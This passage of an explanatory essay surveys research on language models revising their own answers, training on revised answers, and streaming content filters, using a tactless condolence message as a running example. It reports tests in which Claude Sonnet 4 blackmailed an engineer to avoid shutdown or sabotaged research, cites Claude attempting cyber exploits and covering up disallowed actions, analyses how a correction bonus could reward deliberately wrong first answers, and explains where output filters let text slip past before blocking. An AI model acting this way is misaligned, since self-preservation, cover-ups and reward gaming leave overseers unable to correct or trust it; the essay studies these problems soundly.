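Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B, a larger model, revised the same set of drafts, all written by Llama. After revision, 76% of Llama's versions met the word count and the other requirements, compared with 17% of Qwen's, so differences in the first drafts do not explain the gap.

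Most failed attempts (79–90%, depending on the type of rule) included an exact copy of an earlier draft. In one experiment, once two models had begun repeating themselves, Jiang and colleagues deleted all but the current draft and feedback from their input. The models became 42 and 49 percentage points more likely to produce something new at the next step, but their eventual success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points.

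A rejected sentence may lead a model to write something similar in the next version. Removing old drafts can help the model avoid this, but it may then write a different bad version. In some other models and tasks, removing the history made them more likely to repeat themselves.

Outside feedback can also come from a search engine or other tools. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several correction methods on sets of about 100 questions. One, Reflexion, has a model write down lessons from its failed attempts. It raised average accuracy on school mathematics from 86.5% to 89.9% with outside tools, but lowered it to 67.6% without them.

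But in the same tests, Self-Refine raised the mathematics score to 91.7% without tools, using only the model's own feedback, so Huang's negative result does not hold for every method and task. Tie and colleagues also found that reasoning models gained little from extra correction, perhaps because they had already corrected themselves while working out the first answer.

A model can't use a search engine to find out whether its condolences will hurt this particular mother. A friend of hers could tell it, if the system let the friend read the draft. The mother's own complaint would be excellent feedback, but it would come only after she had read the sentence.

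### When a second draft makes things worse

A model can change a right answer into a wrong one, so revision can do harm as well as good. The recovery rate is the share of wrong drafts that revision puts right, and the harm rate is the share of right drafts that it spoils. If $A$ is the share of drafts that were right to begin with, $R$ is the recovery rate and $H$ is the harm rate, then revision fixes $(1-A)R$ of all drafts and spoils $AH$. The net change in accuracy is

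$$\Delta=(1-A)R-AH$$

Suppose a model fixes 35% of its wrong drafts and spoils 2% of its right ones. If 60 of every 100 drafts are right, it fixes 14 of the 40 wrong ones and spoils 1.2 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 12.8 percentage points. If 95 are right, it fixes 1.75 and spoils 1.9, so accuracy falls by 0.15 points. The rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the model has fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones to spoil.

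Revision stops helping when $A$ reaches $R/(R+H)$, which is about 94.6% in this example. The rates may change as a model improves, since the errors that remain are probably harder to fix.

Zhang, at Nokia Bell Labs, used this formula to study 29 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered a question and then reconsidered its answer without outside help. The questions tested reading comprehension, school mathematics, and whether a set of correlations supports a claim about cause and effect. Three of the results show how the starting accuracy affects the outcome:

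| Model and task | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, reading | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

The two Llama models had the same recovery rate. The smaller one changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose a great deal because it had so few right answers to begin with. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy fell.

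Across all the models and tasks, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 cases. It did worst on reading questions, where it lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models.

The wording of the request to revise also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for reconsidering the same answers to reading questions. Some encouraged the model to keep its answer and others to change it. Average accuracy fell with all five, and it fell least with a neutral request to double-check. When the instruction encouraged change more strongly, the models lost more correct answers than they gained.

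An instruction can also make a model too cautious. In one mathematics test, Olmo 3 7B was told to keep its answer unless it found a definite contradiction. It almost always kept its answer, so revision changed none from wrong to right or from right to wrong, and its score stayed at 533 out of 1,319.

### Deciding when to revise

If a system could predict which drafts would benefit from revision, it could revise only those. Zhang trained small programs called gates to make this prediction and trigger revisions, based on the first answer and signs of how confident the model was. Predicting whether revision will help is harder than detecting a wrong answer, because the model might get the question wrong again.

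The results varied a lot:

| Model and task | Keep the first answer | Always revise | Use a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, reading | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

For Qwen2.5, the gate made a harmful procedure useful. For Llama, it added almost nothing, since revising every answer already worked well. For Qwen3 Coder, it eliminated a gain of nearly 28 points.

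Zhang also had the system choose among the three policies for each model and task, but in 10 of the 82 cases the chosen policy was still less accurate than the first answers. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because it is unclear from the surviving records whether every gate was tested on questions outside its training data.

Zhang's gates also needed training questions with known answers. A developer building one for condolences would have to collect first drafts and revisions, then ask bereaved people which they preferred. The gate would learn to predict their preferences, and might do badly with someone in unusual circumstances.

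### Tasks the model can check

Stav and colleagues argue that the task largely determines whether intrinsic self-correction works. They tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Google's Gemini, on logic problems, reasoning questions and word games. Revision improved the models' average results on every benchmark.

Revision helped most consistently on SAT, a logic problem in which the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed 74% of its wrong solutions and spoiled none of its right ones. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model fixed only 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones. The prompts differed slightly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model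 can critique one kind of work well and another poorly.

To look at this more closely, Stav and colleagues compared 23 kinds of reasoning task. Two other language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored each task for how easy its answers were to check. Tasks that were easier to check tended to gain more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated). Some of the results were:

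| Task | Ease of checking (out of 100) | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 74 | +7.9 points |
| Counting objects | 70 | +10.1 points |
| Zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle | 36 | +16.2 points |
| Judging cartoon captions | 4 | +0.3 points |
| Recognising sarcasm | 18 | −3.4 points |
| Recommending films | 8 | −4.3 points |

The zebra puzzles gained the most, although they aren't especially easy to check. They require a lot of reasoning, and tasks that required more reasoning also tended to gain more (correlation 0.54). The tasks that did worst were mostly hard to check and needed little reasoning. They depend on taste, humour or tone, as does writing a letter of condolence.

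The correlation is based on only 23 tasks and on models' opinions about them, and it was weaker for most of the individual models. It is a reason to doubt that a model can become more tactful by reviewing its draft, but it does not measure tact.

Codenames, one of the word games, comes a little closer because a player has to predict how someone else will take a word. The player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had a chance to reconsider, it changed its clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues think it replaced good clues along with bad ones.

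However, the other four models improved, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which changed 85% of its clues, so revising often is not necessarily a mistake. The game also made prediction easier than in a real conversation, because the same model played both roles and had to predict its own reaction to a word rather than a stranger's.

Models have similar problems with work that has no answer key. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a later round, in which none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

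These tests did not compare work before and after revision. Still, a model that rates its own work above better work will probably criticise its own draft too leniently. A system could use a different model as the critic or hide who wrote the draft, but neither would help if both models missed the same errors.

### Tact and tone

The findings on conversation seem to conflict. Madaan and colleagues saw some of their largest gains when models revised their replies to people, while Stav and colleagues saw the smallest gains on tasks that depend on taste.

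In the Self-Refine experiment, judges picked the better of two replies, so a fuller, more engaging reply could win even if nothing was wrong with the first. The result does not show how often a revision spoiled a reply that already suited the user. Stav and colleagues instead counted right and wrong answers, so they could detect when revision made answers worse.

The first drafts in the Self-Refine experiment may also have been at a disadvantage. The feedback prompt showed the model how to criticize a reply well, including by checking whether it was engaging and understood the user, but the prompt for the first draft contained only examples of requests and replies. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the model these criteria, which a developer could have included in the first prompt. Stav and colleagues avoided this problem by adding no new requirements in their revision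 prompts.

A fair test on condolences would give two writers the same guidance. One would use it to plan a reply, and the other would write freely and then use it to revise. If the planned reply were as good as the revised one, the benefit would come from the guidance and not from the second draft.

A developer can make tact easier to check by turning it into specific questions. Does the reply suggest that another child could make up for the one who died? Does it give advice the mother did not ask for? A model can answer such questions more easily than it can decide whether a draft is "sensitive". The Self-Refine experiments also favour specific questions, because general feedback gave poor results.

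But a checklist moves some of the forethought from the model to the developer, who has to write the checks beforehand and predict what will hurt. Claude Opus 4.5's question to the bereaved father about his partner would pass both of these checks. A developer could add a rule against such questions after reading his reaction, but the rule might remove a question that another father would welcome.

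Strong models already write condolences that avoid the cruder mistakes, so most of their first drafts may be acceptable. If so, automatically revising every draft is likely to spoil more good messages than it fixes bad ones. A model told to find fault with a simple, kind message may make it worse by adding an explanation or a list of support groups.

A hurtful sentence is worse than a slightly clumsy one. Zhang's formula can account for this by weighting spoiled and fixed drafts differently, though the experiments weighted them equally. In the reading test, Llama 3.1 70B fixed 122 answers and spoiled 159. Revision would have been worthwhile if a spoiled answer had mattered only half as much as a fixed one. Similarly, a developer might accept a few duller messages to remove one that tells a mother she can have another baby.

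### Does repeated moral correction improve judgement?

Developers have also asked models to revise their answers to make them fairer and less offensive. They can train a model on the revised answers, as in Constitutional AI, or have the model revise while it is talking to a user. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied the second use.

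Liu and colleagues repeated a general instruction at every round, such as to make sure that the answer was unbiased and did not rely on stereotypes. The answers improved and then stabilized, which they call convergence. Performance levelled off after one round on multiple-choice questions about social bias, and after about six when the model had to make a text less toxic.

To find out why, they examined the activations of Zephyr 7B, a small open model. They trained a classifier to recognise toxic text, used it to find an activation pattern associated with non-toxic language, and measured how strongly this pattern appeared at each round. They also measured the model's uncertainty, which for written text means how much its answers vary in meaning when it responds to the same prompt several times.

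As the rounds went on, the moral pattern became stable and uncertainty fell. Changes in the pattern predicted, with about 83% accuracy, whether uncertainty would rise or fall. Liu and colleagues conclude that the instructions activate moral concepts, which reduce the model's uncertainty and so cause its answers to settle. The prediction test supports a link between the two measurements but does not establish that one causes the other.

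A model can be certain and wrong. If it answers the bereaved mother ten times and suggests another baby each time in different words, its uncertainty is low because the answers mean much the same thing. Similarly, a model could revise a condolence message until the text stopped changing and still end up with a platitude.

The strongest evidence against better judgement as the explanation is that the model followed whichever instruction it had just received, even an immoral one. When Liu and colleagues gave immoral instructions at every round, the model's activations also settled, but on the toxic side. When they inserted immoral instructions at only the second, fifth and eighth rounds, the activations immediately became much more toxic, despite the moral instructions in earlier rounds.

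Revision did more than lower the model's uncertainty. The texts became less toxic, the answers to the bias questions improved, and the model's confidence became a better guide to whether its answers were right. The model seems to have contained some relevant knowledge that it did not use until prompted. Liu and colleagues accept that this kind of correction is superficial, citing earlier work in which it did not greatly change the immoral content of a model's internal activations.

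Fairness is also sometimes easier to check than tact. The bias questions had right answers, and a developer can test other replies by changing one detail in the message. For example, a model might ask a bereaved father how his partner is coping but ask a bereaved mother about her own feelings. Swapping "father" and "mother" would expose the difference, though someone would still have to decide whether it is unfair.

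No such swap would expose the problem with "You can have another baby", and a toxicity classifier would probably pass it. A better test of judgement would use pairs of conversations where the same sentence is hurtful in one and helpful in the other. The model would have to remove it from the first reply and leave it in the second. Researchers could then calculate recovery and harm rates for tact, as Zhang did for mathematics.

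## Training models on revised answers

A developer can spare the reader the wait for critique-and-revise by running the procedure in advance on thousands of practice messages and training a model on the revised answers. When the bereaved mother writes to that model, it sends her its first draft without revising it. If the training has worked, that draft is about as good as an earlier model's revised one.

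### How Constitutional AI works

In the best-known version, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles about harm and called the list a constitution. Their method has a supervised stage, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. The revising happens in the supervised stage.

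The researchers began with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app called VeryEasyHack (a name the researchers made up). They then tell the model to identify what is harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. When they tell it to remove the harmful content, it writes a new reply advising against the hacking.

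They did this four times for each of 182,831 prompts, choosing a principle at random each time. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a model generated the rest.

The researchers then paired each prompt with its revised answers, leaving out the draft and the critique. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on these pairs, meaning one that could predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to another 135,296 prompts.

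If $x$ is the prompt, $y_0$ the draft, $c$ the critique and $y_1$ the revision, one round of revising produces answers with probability

$$P(y_1\mid x)=\sum_{y_0,\,c}P(y_0\mid x)\,P(c\mid x,y_0)\,P(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)$$

Fine-tuning minimises $-\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x)]$ on samples from this process. The loss is lowest when the new model gives each answer the same probability as the whole process did, so the model learns to do in one step what used to take three. It also learns the mistakes that the revisers miss. If they leave "You can have another baby" in 2 of every 100 answers, a model that matches the process perfectly will write it just as often.

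### What the revisions changed

Bai and colleagues scored the drafts and revisions with models trained to predict human preferences. Harmlessness scores rose with every revision, although when the researchers read the answers, they found that the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Helpfulness scores fell. Some of that drop is unavoidable when the user has asked for something harmful, but heavy revision could also make replies about grief less useful.

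The researchers also had models revise their answers without critiquing them first. Small models did worse without the critique, but for large ones it made almost no difference. The largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were still generally less harmful than its drafts. A model can apparently improve an answer without correctly identifying what was wrong with it, at least when the instruction to revise already names the kind of fault.

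Crowdworkers then compared the fine-tuned model with others in conversation. They found it less harmful than the model trained only to be helpful, but more harmful than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. They also found it less helpful than either. The later reinforcement learning made it less harmful than both.

Models given too much of that reinforcement learning began adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to hostile prompts, including a question about whether white people are superior. The phrase is kind, but a bereaved parent might reasonably find it impersonal coming from a model that says it to everyone.

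### Does earlier revision count as forethought?

The argument that it does is that some model detected the trouble, fixed it and was trained on the fix before the mother wrote her message. The new model's first draft no longer contains the trouble, so nobody has to catch it and she doesn't have to wait. Schegloff and colleagues similarly suggested that adults may correct children until the children can monitor their own speech.

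However, the trained model may neither plan nor check anything before it replies. It may just have become less likely to generate the sentence, much as the subject of promotion may never occur to the junior colleague in Leibo and colleagues' example. The reply to the mother reflects a habit the model acquired from earlier checking on other people's messages.

A habit learned from revised answers works as well as forethought when a new message resembles those in the training data. It can fail when the message is unusual, which is when a person would stop and think. So whether this training can replace thinking ahead depends on how far it generalises.

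### Teaching the reasons

The most useful evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

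The researchers fine-tuned it on different sets of examples, measured in millions of tokens:

| Training examples | Size | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
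| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | not stated | 19% |

To produce the advice, Claude first answered the user with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is much fuller than the 2022 list. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. The training had almost no effect without this rewrite.

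This is strong evidence that revising the training examples can improve a model's first attempt, but weaker evidence that the improvement came from writing a second draft. The rewriter had the relevant passage of the constitution, while the first writer had only a general instruction, so the extra guidance may explain much of the difference. The Self-Refine experiments had the same problem. Kutasov and colleagues expect that newer models could combine the two steps and write the good answer straight away.

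The advice examples also generalised better. The user has the dilemma in these examples and the model only discusses it, whereas in the tests the model has to act. The model trained on them still did better on a separate automated audit than the models trained on imitations of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such imitations, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

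Kutasov and colleagues also quote some of the model's reasoning from the blackmail test. After the advice training, the model lists five options, considers blackmail first, rejects it as manipulative and decides to comply with the shutdown. This is forethought in the strict sense, since the model weighs a bad action before acting. The training examples contained no private reasoning, only explanations addressed to the user. But the researchers chose this single excerpt, and it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

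The advice format might suit tact well. A reply to the bereaved mother should not explain why it avoids mentioning another baby, but a reply to her friend, who wants to know what to write in a card, could. A developer could train a model on conversations with the friend and then test its replies to the mother.

### Why the lesson may not carry over

Good test results don't show how a model will behave elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have engaged in notable unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey adds that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to anticipate how its training will shape alignment. We can't tell from the incidents alone whether the training covered similar cases but didn't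 carry over to these, or never covered similar cases at all.

Later training may also undo the lesson. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, and found that the benefit survived reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, by contrast, the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason, and training on aligned documents instead made little difference in realistic tests. The two experiments used different models and documents, and neither used revised answers. For now, it would be unwise to assume that a lesson about tact will survive later training.

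It is also hard to know which lesson a model has learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received identical fine-tuning but learned different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A revised letter of condolence might likewise teach one model never to mention future children and another to focus on the child who died. Both would write the same reply to the mother, but only the second would respond well to the woman who asks about another pregnancy.

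Removing a bad sentence from a training answer may not remove the tendency behind it. Developers sometimes filter undesirable answers out of their training data, but *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. For two unwanted behaviours, blackmail and confusion about dates, the paper found that the main cause was the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, while dropping the prompts did not. Rewriting an answer changes more than filtering does, but in Constitutional AI the model that wrote the harmful draft also wrote the revision. Developers might get better results by having a more tactful model write the revisions.

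### Training the revision itself

A developer can instead train a model to revise well and have it keep revising when people use it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind with a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a question, reads a prompt saying that its solution might contain an error, and answers again without being told whether its first answer was right.

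Models that haven't been trained to revise their answers are often bad at it. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems right at first and only 41.4% after reconsidering. When researchers fine-tuned it on examples of successful corrections, it got better at fixing the mistakes in those examples but worse at fixing its own.

They called the other main failure "behaviour collapse". During training, a model can score equally well by improving its answer between attempts or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Models tend to learn to repeat the first answer, and then do so on new problems even when it is wrong. One fine-tuned version scored 55.0% on both attempts and changed no wrong answers to right ones or right answers to wrong ones.

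To prevent this, SCoRe trains the model in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of the original model. This keeps the two attempts different, so that the model learns to change its answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the bonus is $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number. The model therefore gains $\alpha$ when it corrects a mistake and loses $\alpha$ when it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

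These are the results on 500 mathematics problems:

| Training | First answer right | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| Reward for a single answer | 61.8% | 59.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement in revising came from leaving right answers alone. The rate at which revision made right answers wrong fell from 30% to about 2%, while the rate at which it corrected wrong answers rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

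Behaviour collapse, in which a model makes its best attempt first and then leaves it alone, is a limited problem. We would want the same from a careful speaker, and the only drawback is that any remaining mistakes go uncorrected. Training for a single answer raised accuracy by 9.2 points, and SCoRe's second answer was only 2.6 points more accurate than the answer from that training. On these problems, most of the improvement was possible without having the model revise its answers in use.

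Later methods try to make the model more selective. In *PAG* (2025), the model writes a second answer only if it judges the first to be wrong, a check similar to Zhang's gates. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to correct single steps of their reasoning, and reports that preliminary preference training on those steps made later self-correction more robust than supervised fine-tuning did.

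Training on revised answers does not help much if the model lacks the underlying ability. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them mathematics problems with wrong solutions to correct. The models neither learned to correct themselves nor reasoned better in Korean. A model that cannot tell why a remark would hurt a grieving parent may likewise gain little from practice at revising.

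### Does practice at repair make first drafts careless?

A model that expects to correct itself might take less trouble the first time, and SCoRe's bonus appears to encourage this. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of $\alpha$ above 1, and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplements the method for comparison, uses 10. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the shares of first and second answers that are right, the average total reward, before any penalty for drifting from the original model, is

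$$A_1+A_2+\alpha(A_2-A_1)=(1+\alpha)A_2-(\alpha-1)A_1$$

With $\alpha=10$ this is $11A_2-9A_1$. A model that is right both times scores 2, and a model that is wrong and then right scores 11. In theory, a model that can already answer correctly would therefore score higher by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it.

The bonus is for the second answer, so it encourages deliberately bad first answers only if the training algorithm also credits it to the first. The penalty for drifting also discourages deliberate mistakes, and a good first attempt usually makes a good second one easier.

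In the mathematics experiment, the model's first answers were equally accurate with and without the bonus. In both cases, they were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the answers of the model trained to answer once, a difference of nine problems out of 500. That could be a small effect of dividing the training between two attempts, or it could be chance.

The result for programming is less reassuring, because the training did not improve first attempts. SCoRe raised the share of correct second attempts from 56.7% to 64.6%, but the share of correct first attempts fell from 53.7% to 52.4%. That drop is about two problems in a test of 164, so it is weak evidence that the model became careless on its first attempts.

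The backtracking experiments were slightly more favourable. A model that had learned to delete its mistakes remained somewhat safer than the original even when researchers stopped it from deleting. So there is little sign that practice at repair makes first drafts worse, though it does not reliably make them better. All of these tests concern safety, mathematics or code, where a program or another model can score the answer.

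Constitutional AI's supervised stage avoids the perverse incentive because it leaves the harmful draft out of the new model's training text and does not reward the model for improving on that draft.

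## What reaches the user or the world before a check

Training makes a tactless first draft less likely but does not rule one out, so developers often add a separate program that checks what the model writes. The check can keep a sentence from the reader only if it finishes before the sentence is shown. The same applies to a tool call, a model's request for another program to do something, such as send an email or delete a file.

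| Arrangement | What gets out before the check finishes | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer checking | Nothing | Waiting for the full answer and the check |
| Buffered streaming | Any text that has already left the buffer | A short delay |
| Unbuffered streaming | Everything the model has written so far | None |
| Live speech | Whatever the voice has already spoken | Usually none |
| Tool call that runs at once | The whole action | None |
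| Tool call that needs approval | Nothing | Someone has to decide |

### How much a buffer holds back

Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the system always holds back the latest 40. The user then sees each word 0.8 seconds after the model writes it. If the checker recognises trouble 60 tokens after it begins, the first 20 of those tokens are already on the screen. For a model that writes $v$ tokens a second, a buffer of $B$ tokens and a checker that needs $d$ tokens to recognise the trouble,

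$$\text{delay}=\frac{B}{v},\qquad \text{tokens exposed}=\max(0,\;d-B)$$

A 60-token buffer would have caught everything in this example, at the cost of a 1.2-second delay.

It is hard to choose a buffer length because $d$ varies with the kind of trouble. A very short buffer would be enough for "You can have another baby", because a checker could recognise the trouble as soon as the sentence ends. No buffer would have been long enough for Claude Opus 4.5's question about the bereaved father's partner, because only the father's reaction showed what was wrong with it.

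Later words can also make a sentence acceptable when it would seem harmful alone. A reply might continue, "People may tell you that, and it can hurt to hear." A checker given only the first sentence would delete the start of a sympathetic reply.

Some systems release text in chunks, so a user can receive part of a sentence before the system checks the whole sentence. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes software that checks 200 tokens at a time, along with the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk so that it can check sentences that span two chunks. If the first chunk ends with "You can have another" and the second begins with "baby", the first chunk passes and the mother receives it. The software then checks the complete sentence and blocks the second chunk, but she has already received four of the five words.

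That happens even when the software checks each chunk before sending it. By default, though, NVIDIA's software sends each chunk before checking it, so the user can receive up to 200 tokens of a blocked passage before the stream ends with an error.

### What providers tell developers

Microsoft's Azure service lets developers choose whether text must pass a check before the user sees it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the default setting collects a chunk of text, checks it and then releases or blocks it. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, sends each token to the user immediately and runs the check separately. Microsoft guarantees only that a warning will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At roughly four characters a token, that is 250 tokens, or five seconds of output at 50 tokens a second.

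Microsoft includes a log in which a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the model begins to send them. The filter then identifies the text as copyrighted and stops the stream, after the first words have been sent.

Microsoft first offered the faster setting as a preview to approved customers, then opened it to all customers. Its newer guide, *Content streaming*, recommends the default for public chatbots in regulated industries and the faster setting for internal tools and creative writing. The guide describes the brief appearance of forbidden text as expected behaviour and advises developers to have their own software remove that text from the screen.

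Other providers offer a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that Amazon's Bedrock service by default scans chunks before sending them. In its faster mode, it can block only the chunks that come after the offending one, and it cannot mask sensitive information. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* says that the company's guardrail software checks the whole answer by default, and warns that with streaming, forbidden text "may briefly appear".

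Anthropic's classifiers can stop an answer partway through, which leaves the developer with a fragment. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history, before continuing the conversation. It also recommends showing the user a suitable message, or retrying the request with another Claude model. If the developer clears the history, the user may remember a half-finished sentence that the model has no record of.

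Even the cautious settings have gaps. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer has to look for an error message to find out. Microsoft's main filter categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, none of which covers a tactless remark.

### Speech

In live speech, a model generates a sentence faster than a voice can say it, so some of it can be checked before the user hears it. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes checks that run on the transcript every 100 characters and again at the end. A hundred characters is around 18 words, which take about seven seconds to say. If the model produces that much transcript in one second, the check can stop the voice before the user hears most of those words.

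People have much less time than a voice system to stop an error before it is heard. Nooteboom and Quené's speakers often recognised an error in inner speech and still said its first sound. But a voice system can also be too late, especially if the problem comes in the opening words or the developer has set the check to run only at the end. The listener then hears the voice break off mid-sentence, much as the driver did after starting to say "cop".

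OpenAI's software also tracks what has been released. If the user interrupts, one version cuts the stored audio back to the part the user heard. This prevents the model from continuing as if the user had heard a sentence that was never played.

### Answers that disappear

In January 2025, many people saw the Chinese company DeepSeek's app check answers only after it had started showing them. Fortune (2025) reported that when a user asked the R1 model about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began writing about the 1989 massacre. The app then deleted the answer and displayed "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." When asked about the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority in China, the model wrote paragraphs about human rights violations before the same message appeared.

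The app deleted answers at different points. In PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025), it identified the photograph and gave its date before stopping at the word "Tiananmen". In KRDO's *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship* (2025), R1 was asked about Hong Kong in 2019. It gave a detailed account of the protests, and in at least one test it concluded that a later security law had led to a "significant erosion of civil liberties". The app erased answers to this question either while R1 was still writing or shortly afterwards.

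Asia Business Daily relayed the account of a Guardian reader in Mexico who asked whether Chinese law recognises freedom of speech and saw text vanish before the final answer arrived. These reports describe what users saw and do not establish how the app worked. One would expect this pattern from a filter that runs separately from the model, after the text is on the screen.

A reader could infer from DeepSeek's stock message only that someone did not want the app to discuss the subject, not whether the answer was false or which part of it was unacceptable. An openly marked correction is more informative. If the app had given the wrong year for the photograph and then written "Correction: it was 1989, not 1990", the reader would have known what was wrong and could have checked the new date.

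However, deleting text can reveal things that a correction would hide. The deleted answers showed users roughly where the limits were. If DeepSeek had buffered its text, they would have seen only a refusal. If it had replaced the account of Hong Kong with an official version labelled as a correction, some would have believed that the first account was mistaken. When a system buffers its text, readers cannot tell whether it censored an answer or only removed a tactless sentence.

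Deleting text also protects people who have not yet read it. At 50 tokens a second, a model writes almost 40 words a second, while people read about four. If the system deletes a sentence half a second after it appears, the mother may still be reading the condolences above it. With a delay of five seconds, she could have read about 20 words of what came next.

If she has read the sentence, deleting it may be worse than acknowledging it. She knows that the chatbot suggested another baby and then withdrew the suggestion without comment, and she no longer has the text to show anyone. A marked correction could admit that the remark was hurtful and that nobody can replace her son. But it would keep the remark in front of her, and would alert her to it if she had missed it.

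### Monitors that read along

A streaming monitor checks an answer as the model writes it. Ordinary checkers do this badly because they were trained on complete answers and treat each fragment as if it were complete. In *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter detector trained on complete answers wrongly stopped about 37% of harmless answers when it read them token by token.

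Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, is trained on labels for individual words. They assembled about 29,000 answers, some 12,800 of them harmful. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful words. The labels are crude, because if the model had marked the sentence about another baby as harmful, "baby" would count as a harmful word there, although the word itself is innocent.

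In training, the monitor learns to score both individual tokens and the whole answer, and is penalised for rating an answer harmful without rating any of its tokens harmful. In use, it scores only the tokens, one by one as they appear, and stops the answer once it has flagged $k$ of them. Raising $k$ reduces false alarms but lets more harm through. As Li and colleagues raised it, the share of stopped answers that were really harmful rose from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught fell from 99% to 91%.

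The version with 7 billion parameters missed about 3% of harmful answers and wrongly stopped about 2% of harmless ones. It stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%.

Those percentages are measured from the start of the answer, not from where the harm begins, so they do not show how much harmful text came out first. The harmful answers in the collection averaged over 400 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words. Nearly half of their sentences were harmful, which gives a monitor plenty of early evidence. If a kind letter has one tactless sentence near the end, a monitor has no evidence of the problem until that sentence is written.

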